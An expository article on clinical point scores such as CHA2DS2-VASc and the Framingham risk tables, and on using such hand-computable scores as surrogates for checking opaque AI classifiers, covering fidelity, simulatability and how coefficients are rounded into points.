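# Clinical Point Scores as Hand-Checkable Surrogates for Opaque AI Classifiers

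## Point scores, opaque classifiers and the idea of a surrogate

A clinical point score is a rule that assigns whole-number points to a few named facts about a patient, adds them, and converts the total into a risk or a risk class. The rule is usually printed as a points table, which lists the points for each fact and the meaning of each total, so anyone with the table can redo the sum. Nobody can follow the steps of an opaque AI classifier, but if a short points table reproduced its outputs closely enough, a doctor, a regulator or a patient's lawyer could check those outputs by hand.

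### One patient, scored by hand

CHA2DS2-VASc is a score for people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. Lip, Nieuwlaat and colleagues (2010), in *Refining Clinical Risk Stratification for Predicting Stroke*, gave it this points table:

| Fact | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Heart failure or weak left ventricle | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 |
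| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke, mini-stroke or other clot | 2 |
| Vascular disease | 1 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 |
| Female sex | 1 |

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman has high blood pressure and diabetes but none of the other conditions on the list. She gets one point for each diagnosis, one for her age band and one for her sex, for a total of 4. Lip and colleagues count 0 as low risk, 1 as intermediate and 2 or more as high, so she is high risk.

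Every step of that is open to dispute, and cardiologists do dispute the point for female sex, which the 2024 European guidelines dropped. MDCalc, an online reference for clinical calculators, now advises clinicians to use the version without it, to prescribe anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots) at 2 points or more, and to consider them at 1. The review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* objects that women with the disorder have more strokes than men even after allowing for other risk factors. Without that point, our patient scores 3 and still qualifies for the drug. A reader with no training in statistics can understand the disagreement and see what difference it makes to the patient.

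By contrast, the model that Xi (2026) describes in *An artificial intelligence model demonstrates the potential for improving the efficiency* combines electronic health records with electrocardiograms to select patients for structural heart disease screening. An electrocardiogram is a voltage trace, and nobody can calculate the model's output by hand from a trace and a patient's record. If the model flags our patient, her doctor can act on the flag or ignore it, but cannot retrace the calculation behind it.

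Such a model is usually called a black box, which means the same as "opaque model." Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because it is proprietary. Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Outsiders can't retrace a secret model's calculations, even if they are quite simple.

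### Surrogates, fidelity and accuracy

A global surrogate is a simple model that someone builds to imitate an opaque model over its whole range of inputs. (A local surrogate imitates it only around one case.) Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the task as a minimisation. Call the opaque model, or "teacher", $h$. From some class of simple models, choose the $g$ that minimises

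$$L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

where $L$ measures how far $g$ departs from the teacher, $R$ measures how complicated $g$ is, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Nothing in the formula refers to what happened to the patients.

Most surrogates are approximate because their builders require them to agree with the classifier only on a finite set of cases. Exact surrogates also exist. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that turns a forest of decision trees into a single tree with identical predictions for every possible input. The method finds the smallest such tree, but that tree can still be large. Point scores are further limited because they add up each fact's contribution separately and leave out interactions, where one fact matters more or less depending on another.

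Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's output matches the teacher's. For yes-or-no outputs, *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines it as the fraction of examples that both models classify alike. The paper also gives a version that weights examples by their probability, which makes explicit that fidelity depends on the population. A surrogate that matches its teacher on 95% of one hospital's patients may match it less often on another's.

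Predictive accuracy, by contrast, is how well a model's output matches what happened to the patients. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure the two separately by scoring each simple predictor twice, once against the real outcome and once against the black box's output.

A surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose an opaque model is right about 80 patients in 100, and a surrogate gives the same yes-or-no answer as the model for 90 of the 100, a fidelity of 90%. Each of the 10 disagreements turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so the surrogate could be right about as few as 70 patients or as many as 90.

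A surrogate with high fidelity can still reach its outputs using different information from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may make no use of race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

Three more measures turn up constantly in this literature.

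AUROC, which medical papers usually call the c-statistic, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the three-class form of CHA2DS2-VASc, Lip and colleagues measured 0.606, which they call modest.

Calibration is whether predicted risks match observed rates, so that about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. Among Lip and colleagues' 1,084 patients the one-year rate at a total of 4 was 1.9%, and a table with that figure printed on it would have been badly calibrated for a later Swedish cohort of 182,678, where the rate at the same total was 4.8%. (The smaller study had so few patients at that total that chance alone could explain the difference.)

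Kappa measures how far two classifications agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high. CHA2DS2-VASc put 75.7% of Lip and colleagues' patients in the high-risk class, so a surrogate that called every patient high-risk would agree with it on 75.7% of them but have a kappa of 0.

### What it means to run a model by hand

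Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out a model's output from its inputs without running the model. In the standard account, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggests that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and "in *reasonable* time step through every calculation" that leads to the prediction.

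Lipton concedes that a reasonable time for working through a model is subjective, but argues that human cognition is limited enough to keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. It follows that no family of models is simulatable by nature. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton also separates the size of a model from the length of one computation. A decision tree may have thousands of branches while any single patient passes through only a dozen. CHA2DS2-VASc is small on both counts, with eight rows and one short addition. A point score with sixty rows and negative points would lose much of what makes point scores attractive.

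*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still follows Lipton, capping the depth of its decision trees so that a person can work through them. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, explain why this matters in practice. A defence attorney whose client has received a risk score may want to check that it was calculated correctly and argue about how much a small change in the client's facts would have altered it. Slack and colleagues also had people do such tasks, and accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

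The attorney's two wishes correspond to two tests that *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed for experiments on people. In forward simulation, participants get an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, they also get the output and must identify a change to the input that would make the model give a different one. A common variant supplies the changed input and asks for the new output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this variant to language models and asks for the prediction once without an explanation and once with it, so that any improvement can be attributed to the explanation.

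Forward simulation and the counterfactual are both easy for our patient. The first is the sum above, and "high risk" is the correct answer even if she never has a stroke. For the counterfactual, she would have to lose three of her four points to leave the high-risk class. Her blood pressure and diabetes account for only two, so no change in her diagnoses would be enough on the 2010 table.

That exercise shows that a person can calculate the score. If the score is a surrogate, though, the overseer wants to learn about another model, and calculating the score correctly is only part of what that requires.

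### Two gaps

Each patient gets three answers, one from the opaque model, one prescribed by the surrogate, and one written down by the person applying the surrogate. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's answers match the model's. Execution accuracy is how often someone who applies a score by hand gets the total or class that the score prescribes. An overseer who checks the model by hand compares the person's answer with the model's, so imperfect fidelity and execution errors can both affect the comparison.

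For a yes-or-no output the arithmetic is short. Let the surrogate match the model with probability $f$, let the person execute the surrogate correctly with probability $e$, and assume that the two kinds of error are independent. The person's answer can match the model's in two ways. Either the surrogate matches and the person executes it correctly, or the surrogate is wrong about the model and the person slips, and the slip flips the answer back. Hence

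$$P(\text{person matches model}) = fe + (1-f)(1-e)$$

With $f = 0.90$ and $e = 0.85$, the first term is 0.765, the second is 0.015, and the total is 0.78. A surrogate with 90% fidelity, used by people who are right 85% of the time, therefore reproduces the model for 78 patients in 100. These values are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Rudin also uses 90% agreement as an example, to stress that such an explanation is wrong one time in ten.

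In 13.5 of the other 22, the surrogate matched the model but the person made a mistake in applying it. In the remaining 8.5, the person applied the surrogate correctly, but it didn't match the model. An overseer sees the same disagreement with the machine either way, but with these numbers should suspect the hand computation first.

If the errors are not independent, the match rate can change considerably even with $f$ and $e$ fixed. If no patient is affected by both kinds of error, 25 patients in 100 are affected by one or the other, and the match rate is 75%. If the person makes a mistake on every patient the surrogate gets wrong, the match rate rises to 95%, but 10 of those 95 matches are two mistakes cancelling out. Two mistakes always cancel when the output is yes or no, but with three risk classes the second mistake may lead to a third answer.

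Average fidelity can also hide poor agreement near the threshold. Suppose the surrogate always matches the model for 80 clear-cut patients in 100, but only half the time for the 20 near the threshold. Its overall fidelity is still 0.90. For those 20 patients, however, $f$ is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.5 whatever $e$ is, so careful arithmetic doesn't help. These are also the patients people are most likely to argue about.

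Execution accuracy depends on whether one counts correct totals or correct classes. Someone who forgets our patient's diabetes gets a total of 3 instead of 4 but still assigns the right class.

The formula also assumes that the person and the model start from the same facts, which may not be true. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. (With exactly 130 inputs and independent errors, the figure would be about 73%.) A careful hand computation from the true facts could then disagree with the machine's output because the machine had the wrong inputs, and an overseer would want to find such disagreements.

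### Three roles for the same table

A points table looks the same wherever its numbers came from, but its purpose determines what counts as an error.

Clinicians built CHA2DS2-VASc from known risk factors to predict patient outcomes. It doesn't approximate a larger model, so it is judged against those outcomes, and of the two gaps only the one between person and score applies. The same is true of scores that a computer learns directly from outcomes. Vidal and Ferry describe a method for learning such scores, SLIM, which searches for small whole-number points that misclassify as few training cases as possible while using few facts.

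Other scores are simplified forms of a known equation. Lip and colleagues note that the Framingham stroke score is based on a mathematical equation, unlike CHADS2, the forerunner of CHA2DS2-VASc, which gives two points for an earlier stroke and one for each of four other risk factors. When the equation is public, anyone can compute both versions for any patient and see exactly how much the rounding changed the result.

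A point score can also be built to imitate an opaque model. It is then judged against the model's output, and there is no equation to look up. If the model is secret, an overseer can measure fidelity only on cases for which somebody has obtained the model's answer. Vidal and Ferry observe that the software for training simple models on outcomes could be reused directly by replacing the outcomes with the outputs of the opaque model, called the teacher. Two tables could list the same facts in the same format and differ only in which column of data they were trained on, yet support different conclusions. If an outcome-trained score disagrees with an opaque model about a patient, either may be right, but an imitation that disagrees with its teacher has failed at its one task, even if the patient's later history bears it out.

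Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should rely on predictors that are simple from the start, and reports that a three-rule list using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does. Vidal and Ferry share the preference but hold that more complex models predict better in many situations. An overseer often doesn't get to choose the model. If a hospital already runs an opaque model and plans to keep using it, a scorecard that predicts better won't show what that model is doing, so the overseer has to rely on an imitation of it, with both of the imitation's gaps.

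## How Framingham and CHA2DS2-VASc got their points

Statisticians at the Framingham Heart Study derived the points in their scores from a fitted equation, using steps that researchers still use. The cardiologists behind CHA2DS2-VASc and its forerunner, CHADS2, chose the points themselves, without an equation. A surrogate for an opaque model resembles the Framingham scores in that its points must follow an existing, more complicated model.

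### The Framingham equation

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a town west of Boston since 1948, examining them at intervals and recording who develops heart disease. Its statisticians have been fitting risk equations to the results since the 1960s. For the coronary score of 1998, Wilson, D'Agostino and colleagues (1998), in *Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease Using Risk Factor Categories*, took 2,489 men and 2,856 women aged 30 to 74 who had come for an examination in the early 1970s without overt coronary disease. Over the next 12 years 383 of the men and 227 of the women developed it, which makes 610 events. (The definition includes angina as well as heart attacks and coronary deaths.)

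They fitted a separate Cox regression for each sex. A Cox regression assumes that a person's rate of new disease at any moment is a baseline rate, the same for everyone, multiplied by a factor that depends on the person's characteristics. That factor is the exponential of a weighted sum, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights, or coefficients. For men the coefficient of smoking is 0.52337, so a smoker develops coronary disease at $e^{0.52337}$, or about 1.69, times the rate of an otherwise identical non-smoker. The ten-year risk is then

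$$\text{risk} = 1 - S_0^{\,e^{L-G}}$$

where $L$ is the patient's own weighted sum, $G$ is the same sum at the cohort's average values, and $S_0$ is the chance of staying free of the disease for ten years at those averages (0.90015 for men).

Wilson and colleagues work through one patient, a 55-year-old smoker without diabetes. His total cholesterol is 250, his HDL ("good") cholesterol is 39 and his blood pressure is 146/88. His weighted sum is 4.4478, which is 1.3503 above the average of 3.0975. The exponential of 1.3503 is 3.86, so his predicted risk is $1 - 0.90015^{3.86}$, or 33%.

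This sum uses age in years but groups cholesterol and blood pressure into categories, with cut-offs that Wilson and colleagues took from US guidelines. If the two blood pressure readings fall into different categories, the higher category counts. This man's upper reading is in stage I hypertension and his lower one only in "high normal", so he counts as stage I.

None of this is difficult with a calculator, but hardly anyone can raise 0.90015 to the power 3.86 in their head.

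### Turning coefficients into points

Sullivan, Massaro and D'Agostino published the conversion procedure as a tutorial in 2004. In outline, as Sullivan (2004), in *Lessons Learned From Cardiovascular Risk Models*, presents it, the steps are these:

1. Fit the equation.
2. Cut each factor into categories and give each category a reference value, such as 62 for ages 60 to 64. For a yes-or-no fact the values are 1 and 0.
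3. Choose a base category for each factor. It earns 0 points, healthier categories earn fewer than 0 and less healthy ones earn more.
4. Fix a constant, $B$, which is the amount of the weighted sum that one point will stand for. Framingham uses the increase that goes with five years of age.
5. Compute the points for each category and round to the nearest whole number:

$$\text{points} = \text{round}\left(\frac{\beta \times (\text{category value} - \text{base value})}{B}\right)$$

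6. For every possible total, multiply by $B$, add back what the base categories contribute to the sum, and put the result through the original equation to get a risk.

In an example with invented coefficients, each year of age adds 0.05 to the sum. Five years add 0.25, so $B$ is 0.25. Smoking has a coefficient of 0.65, so it is worth 0.65 / 0.25 = 2.6 points, which rounds to 3. If the base age band is 35 to 39, with a reference value of 37, someone aged 60 to 64 gets 0.05 × (62 − 37) / 0.25 = 5 points.

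Such a table can be read as measuring every risk factor in units of ageing. In the example, smoking adds as much risk as being 13 years older according to the equation, and 15 years older according to the table.

The same recipe accounts for the 1998 score sheet. In the equation for men, five years of age add 5 × 0.04826 = 0.2413. Dividing the smoker's contributions by that number, and counting his age from 35, reproduces all the points that Wilson and colleagues give him:

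| Fact | Contribution to the sum | Divided by 0.2413 | Points on the sheet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age 55, counted from 35 | 0.965 | 4.00 | 4 |
| Total cholesterol 250 | 0.505 | 2.09 | 2 |
| HDL cholesterol 39 | 0.243 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stage I hypertension | 0.522 | 2.16 | 2 |
| Smoker | 0.523 | 2.17 | 2 |
| Total | 2.758 | 11.43 | 11 |

The sheet converts 11 points into a risk of 31%, which can also be checked. A 35-year-old man with every other factor at its base level has a sum of 1.689, and 11 points add 11 × 0.2413 = 2.654. The equation converts the total, 4.343, into a risk of 31%. Before rounding, it gave 33% for the man who scored 11 points. The whole difference comes from the 0.43 of a point that rounding removed.

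Wilson and colleagues also score a man who is the same except that he has diabetes and doesn't smoke. Diabetes is worth 1.78 points before rounding and 2 after, so he also gets 11 points and a risk of 31%, which agrees with the equation. The sheet gives both men the same risk, although the equation's estimates for them differ by about two percentage points.

### Where the recipe needs judgement

The recipe for assigning points is mechanical only when each factor adds to the sum linearly. Wilson and colleagues found that risk levels off in old age among women, so they added an age-squared term. In their equation, going from age 40 to 45 adds 0.55 to the sum, while going from 60 to 65 adds only 0.01. Whoever makes the table therefore has to decide which five years one point stands for.

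The later Framingham score has a milder form of the same problem. *General cardiovascular risk profile for use in primary care* (D'Agostino, Vasan and colleagues, 2008) widened the outcome from coronary disease to all cardiovascular disease, including stroke and heart failure. It fitted Cox regressions to 8,491 participants, of whom 1,174 had a first event within 12 years, using age, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, treatment for high blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. It offered two simple scores, one of which needs no laboratory test. The equation for men, printed in full in MSD Manuals' *Framingham 10-year risk of general cardiovascular disease in men (2008 paper)*, multiplies the logarithm of age by 3.06117, so aging from 40 to 45 adds 0.36 to the sum and aging from 60 to 65 adds 0.25.

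Interactions are harder to fit into a points table. The score sheets for the 2001 US cholesterol guidelines, which Sullivan reproduces, print a column for each decade of age. A man in his thirties gets 8 points for smoking, a man in his forties 5, a man in his fifties 3, and a man from 60 to 79 gets 1. The points for very high cholesterol fall from 11 to 1 over the same ages. So a points table can represent an interaction if its makers know about it beforehand and are willing to print the extra columns. The user then has to find the right column as well as the right row. An opaque model may contain any number of interactions that nobody has listed, and each one added to the table makes it larger.

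Builders also have to choose $B$. A smaller $B$ reduces rounding error but gives larger point values, which are harder to add. When age is in the score, the effect of five years of age is a sensible choice. Without age, builders often use the smallest coefficient, so that the weakest factor is worth one point. *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days* (Vanniyasingam, Rodseth and colleagues, 2016) did this for a three-item score for patients about to have vascular surgery. Of the 850 patients, 75 had a cardiac event. Diabetes had the smallest coefficient, 0.7262, and got 1 point. A raised level of a heart hormone had a coefficient 2.9 times as large and got 3 points. Surgery on the aorta or the arteries of the pelvis, rather than those of the leg, had a coefficient about 1.3 times as large and got 1 point. The risk runs from 2.49% for a total of 0 to 49.10%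 for a total of 5.

How much the choice can matter shows in a score from January 2026. Iossa, Ferrone and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Internal Validation of a Bailout Risk Score in PCI*, wanted to predict when a cardiologist who opens a narrowed coronary artery with a drug-coated balloon will have to put in a stent after all. That happened in 58 of 399 narrowings. They followed the Sullivan method and state that $B$ is the smallest coefficient among the statistically significant predictors, 0.452. But 0.452 is the coefficient for narrowings in one particular artery, the left anterior descending, and that predictor was not significant (p = 0.137). The smallest significant coefficient is about 0.78. Here is what each choice does to the points:

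| Predictor | Points with B = 0.452 (published) | Points with B = 0.78 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier bypass surgery | 3 | 2 |
| Narrowing near the start of the artery | 2 | 1 |
| Long narrowing | 2 | 1 |
| Left anterior descending artery | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier stent or balloon treatment | −2 | −1 |
| Cholesterol-lowering drugs | −2 | −1 |

The published points give a long narrowing twice the weight of the choice of artery, although the stated rule would weight them equally. The published table is closer to the fitted equation, so the slip probably did no harm. A reader can find it with a pocket calculator because the paper prints both the odds ratios and the points. When a score is derived from an equation, anyone who has the equation can check the points against it, which is an advantage of such scores.

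### CHADS2: the points came before the data

CHADS2 has no such equation. Gage, Waterman and colleagues (2001), in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke*, made it by combining two older schemes for sorting patients with atrial fibrillation, one from the Atrial Fibrillation Investigators and one from the Stroke Prevention in Atrial Fibrillation trials. They assigned one point each to heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two to an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. They tested the score on a registry of 1,733 Medicare patients aged 65 to 95 who had left hospital without a prescription for warfarin, the standard anticoagulant of the time. Over 2,121 patient-years of follow-up, 94 were readmitted with a stroke caused by a blocked artery.

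Gage and colleagues made CHADS2 by merging existing schemes and assigning points to the result, and they used the registry for validation. Lip and colleagues also describe it as a combination of the two older schemes. Some machine-learning papers give a different history. In *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization*, for example, Shiina, Ikeda and Takano (2026) wrongly name CHADS2 as a score built by rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression.

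The stroke risk for each total score did come from the registry. For totals from 0 to 6, the rates are 1.9, 2.8, 4.0, 5.9, 8.5, 12.5 and 18.2 strokes per 100 patient-years. Each is between 1.43 and 1.48 times the one before. Raw rates based on 94 strokes spread over seven totals would be unlikely to rise so evenly, so these look like values from a fitted curve, and Gage and colleagues report that the rate rises by a factor of about 1.5 per point. If there was a regression, it took the finished score as its input.

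The mistake is small, but it misleads anyone who wants to audit the score. No coefficient exists to show whether 2 is the correct rounding for an earlier stroke. An auditor can ask whether the score predicts well or whether the clinicians had good reasons for their choices, but neither question is about whether someone converted a coefficient correctly. Shiina and colleagues go on to argue that heuristic methods like rounding can't guarantee the best possible accuracy. That may be true, but CHADS2 is evidence about expert judgement rather than rounding.

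### CHA2DS2-VASc: points that restate a rule

Lip and colleagues wanted a score that put fewer patients in the intermediate class than CHADS2 did, and whose low-risk patients really were at low risk. With its original cut-offs, CHADS2 put 61.9% of their patients in the intermediate class, for which many guidelines allowed either warfarin or aspirin. Counting only a total of 1 as intermediate reduced this to 34.9%. The points were the same both times, so choosing the cut-offs is a separate decision from choosing the weights.

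CHA2DS2-VASc is based on a British scheme from 2006, rewritten as a rule in words. The rule has two "definitive" risk factors, an earlier stroke or other clot and age 75 or over. The other six are "combination" risk factors. A patient is at high risk with one definitive factor or at least two combination factors, and at intermediate risk with only one combination factor.

The points follow from the rule. If each definitive factor gets 2 points, each combination factor gets 1, and the high-risk threshold is 2, the score classifies every patient exactly as the rule does. Any other pair of weights would do the same if one definitive factor or two combination factors reached the threshold and one combination factor did not. For example, 5 points and 3 would work with a threshold of 5. The 2 points for "earlier stroke" therefore mean that an earlier stroke alone puts a patient in the high-risk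 class. They are not an estimate that stroke matters twice as much as diabetes.

The weights also reflect evidence about treatment. Lip and colleagues say they made age 75 a definitive factor partly because anticoagulants work well in the elderly. They cite a British trial in patients of that age in which warfarin cut strokes and other clots by 52% compared with aspirin, without increasing major bleeding. A regression that predicts strokes in untreated patients would not contain that information.

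They then tried the score on 1,084 patients from the Euro Heart Survey, which had enrolled 5,333 people with atrial fibrillation at 182 hospitals in 35 countries. The 1,084 had gone home without anticoagulants, and their outcomes after a year were known. Only 25 had had a stroke or another clot. Iossa and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a regression needs about ten events for each predictor. By that standard, 25 events are enough for two or three predictors, but CHA2DS2-VASc has eight rows.

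Lip and colleagues did run a regression on these patients, to see how individual factors related to the outcome. It gives an idea of what would have happened if they had taken the points from it. The third column below is an illustrative calculation that uses the coefficient for diabetes as $B$:

| Fact | Odds ratio in the regression | Points if rounded from it | Actual points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
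| Female sex | 2.53 | 2 | 1 |
| Vascular disease | 2.27 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or clot | 2.22 | 1 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 1.79 | 1 | 1 |
| Age over 75 | 1.46 | 1 | 2 |
| High blood pressure | 1.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Heart failure | 0.72 | −1 | 1 |

A table made this way would subtract a point for heart failure and give none for high blood pressure. (If $B$ were the smallest coefficient, here the one for blood pressure, female sex would be worth dozens of points.) Nobody should use such a table, because the data are too thin. The 95% confidence interval for an earlier stroke runs from 0.78 to 6.35, and only female sex reached statistical significance. Lip and colleagues relied mostly on earlier studies to choose their factors, which was sensible with 25 events.

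A 2007 systematic review, which Lip and colleagues cite, found only four consistent independent risk factors for stroke in these patients: an earlier stroke or mini-stroke, advancing age, high blood pressure and diabetes. Heart failure is not among them, but it adds a point in both scores.

### Dropping the point for sex

The 2024 European guidelines removed female sex, the one factor that stood out in the 2010 regression. The shortened score, called CHA2DS2-VA, keeps the other seven rows unchanged and has a maximum of 8 instead of 9. Critics had argued that being female modifies the effect of age on stroke risk and is not a risk factor in its own right. The guidelines added that the sex point complicates practice for doctors and patients, and that it leaves out people who are non-binary, transgender or taking sex hormones. They graded the evidence for the change at level C, which here means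 expert consensus.

Removing the sex point lowers every woman's total by one and leaves men's totals unchanged. On the 2010 table, a 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure and no other risk factor has 2 points and is at high risk. Without the sex point, she has 1 and is at intermediate risk. But European guidance had already set the threshold for considering anticoagulants one point higher for women than for men. Where doctors followed that guidance, the extra point and the higher threshold cancelled out, so removing both did not change which women met the threshold. Removing the point mattered only where people applied the same threshold to both sexes.

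A committee could make this change by deleting a row, because the table was not derived from a fitted equation. Properly removing a risk factor from a Framingham score means refitting the regression, since the coefficients of related risk factors shift when one is removed. A neural network usually has no row to delete, so its developers would have to retrain it and then find out what else had changed.

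Removing the sex point means the published risk for each total has to be measured again, because those risks came from patients scored with it. In the 2010 data, patients with a total of 1 had an event rate of 0.6% in a year. That group included women with no other risk factor, who now score 0, while women who used to score 2 now score 1.

A committee can also delete a row it dislikes from a surrogate's point table, but the opaque model will still use that information, so the table will only become a less accurate description of the model.

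### Why rough weights often predict well

*Role of New Potential Biomarkers in the Risk of Thromboembolism* criticizes CHA2DS2-VASc for giving most of its items one point each although they contribute unequally to the risk. The description is fair, but equal weighting often does less harm than one would expect. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the general case in a 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes called a linear model "improper" if its weights came from anything other than an optimal fit, such as intuition or equal weighting. In problems such as predicting students' grades, equal weights did nearly as well on new cases as fitted weights, and sometimes better. The modeler mainly had to choose relevant facts and know whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

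Part of the explanation is that two weighted sums of the same facts tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two facts are independent and vary equally, and the ideal weights are 2 and 1. The correlation between the ideal sum and a plain unweighted sum is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+1^2}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.95$$

A sum with one weight wrong by a factor of two still tracks the ideal sum closely. The agreement is better if the facts are positively correlated, as risk factors for heart disease often are, and rises to 0.97 when the correlation between them is 0.3. It gets worse when one fact deserves far more weight than the rest, or when facts that point in the same direction are negatively correlated.

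Sampling error is the other part of the explanation. Fitted weights are best for the sample that produced them, but in a small sample they also reflect chance patterns, as subtracting a point for heart failure would have done. Equal weights can't overfit because they aren't estimated from the data.

Besides their equations, Wilson and colleagues tested a plain count, with one point for each risk factor present. For men, the AUROC was 0.74 with exact measurements, 0.73 with categories and 0.69 with the plain count. For women, the figures were 0.77, 0.76 and 0.72. The count lost about 0.04 compared with the weighted categories, which Wilson and colleagues call a significant falloff. Some of that loss must come from coarser inputs rather than equal weights, because the count also reduced age to a single yes-or-no question (45 or over for men, 55 or over for women) and did much the same to cholesterol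 and blood pressure. The comparison also favoured the fitted equations, because it used the same people whose data had been used to fit the coefficients.

Dawes's argument is about predicting outcomes, and it only partly applies to imitating a model. Outcomes are noisy. If the ideal sum in the example above has a correlation of 0.30 with patient outcomes, the unweighted sum has a correlation of about 0.285, and a study would need a great many patients to detect the difference. An opaque model that always gives the same output for the same input has no such noise. If it computed exactly the ideal sum, the unweighted sum would have a correlation of 0.95 with its output instead of 1, and would misclassify some patients near the threshold. Weights that are good enough for a score like CHA2DS2-VASc may therefore be too rough for a surrogate.

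## What is lost when an equation becomes a points table

A surrogate's fidelity is easiest to measure when the original model is public. The 2001 US cholesterol guidelines (ATP III) provide such a case. They endorsed two ways to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or coronary death: a Framingham equation for computers, and a points table derived from it for pen and paper. Both use age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, treatment for high blood pressure, and smoking. The guidelines tied treatment to three risk groups, divided at 10% and 20%.

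Newer calculators have largely replaced this score, according to MDCalc, but researchers still use the table. *Central Obesity and Estimated Coronary Heart Disease Risk Among Jordanian Women* (2026), for example, uses the women's version to sort its participants into risk groups.

### Fifteen percent in a different group

William Gordon, Michael Steinman and colleagues compared the two versions in a 2010 study, which UCSF's *Simplified heart-risk guideline may miscalculate risk for millions* summarises. They started with 11,967 adults aged 20 to 79 from a national health survey. They excluded people who already had heart disease or an equivalent condition and people with fewer than two risk factors, because the guidelines did not call for a score in either case. They also excluded people on cholesterol-lowering drugs, for whom the model was not designed. The remaining 2,543 people represent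 39 million Americans under the survey's weights. Software computed both versions for everyone, so execution accuracy was perfect and every disagreement is a failure of fidelity.

The table put 15% of these adults, or 5.7 million people, in a different risk group from the equation. It put 10% in a higher group and 5% in a lower one. Raw agreement was 85%, but kappa was 0.69 because it corrects for chance agreement, which was high with 71% of people in the equation's lowest group.

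Agreement was worst at the top. The equation put 2.7 million people above 20%, and the table placed 45% of them in a lower group. It also varied with age and sex:

| Group | Share the table moved to another risk group |
| --- | --- |
| Men | 17% |
| Women | 11% |
| Age 20 to 44 | 7% |
| Age 45 to 64 | 17% |
| Age 65 to 79 | 27% |

Of the women who changed groups, 80% moved up, compared with 64% of the men who did. Most women started in the lowest group and could only move up.

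On average, the table's risk estimates were slightly higher than the equation's, by 0.6 percentage points in men and 0.4 in women. For individual men, however, the table's estimate ranged from 29.4 percentage points below the equation's to 14.5 above. Among people with an equation risk over 10%, 26% had a difference of more than 5 percentage points. The table was much more reliable at low risks. When it gave a risk of 6% or less, it very rarely put people in a different risk group from the equation.

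The guidelines also took LDL ("bad") cholesterol into account, so a change of risk group didn't always change the prescription. Gordon and colleagues had LDL readings for 1,079 people. Of those who changed groups, 25% would also have received a different drug recommendation under the standard thresholds, and 46% under stricter optional ones from 2004. People whose recommendation would have changed make up between 4% and 7% of all the adults the study represents, and most of them would have got more treatment.

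UCSF reports that one of the researchers, Jesse Polansky, was lead plaintiff in a lawsuit accusing Pfizer of promoting the points table to sell more cholesterol drugs. That gave him a stake in the result, but the comparison involves little judgement, and anyone with the survey data and the two formulas can repeat it.

### Bands, rounding and the lookup table

Gordon and colleagues give the example of a 45-year-old male smoker with total cholesterol of 170, HDL of 38 and an untreated blood pressure of 125. The equation puts his risk at 7%. On the points table, he gets 3 points for age, 3 for cholesterol, 5 for smoking, 2 for HDL and none for blood pressure. His total of 13 corresponds to a 12% risk, which puts him in a higher risk group.

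Much of the gap comes from cutting continuous measurements into bands. At 45, he is at the bottom of the 45-to-49 age band. His cholesterol is in the lower half of the 160-to-199 band, and his HDL, where higher is better, is near the top of the "under 40" band. The table gives him the points of a typical member of each band, who is older and has worse cholesterol. Changing his age to 47 and his cholesterol to 180 in the equation, with everything else the same, raises his risk from 7.4% to 9.5%, so those two bands explain nearly half of the gap.

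The table comes much closer to the equation for the demonstration patient on Sullivan's slides, a 52-year-old smoker with cholesterol of 220, HDL of 45 and an untreated blood pressure of 146. His age, cholesterol and HDL are all in the middle of their bands. The equation gives him 17%, and his 14 points correspond to 16%.

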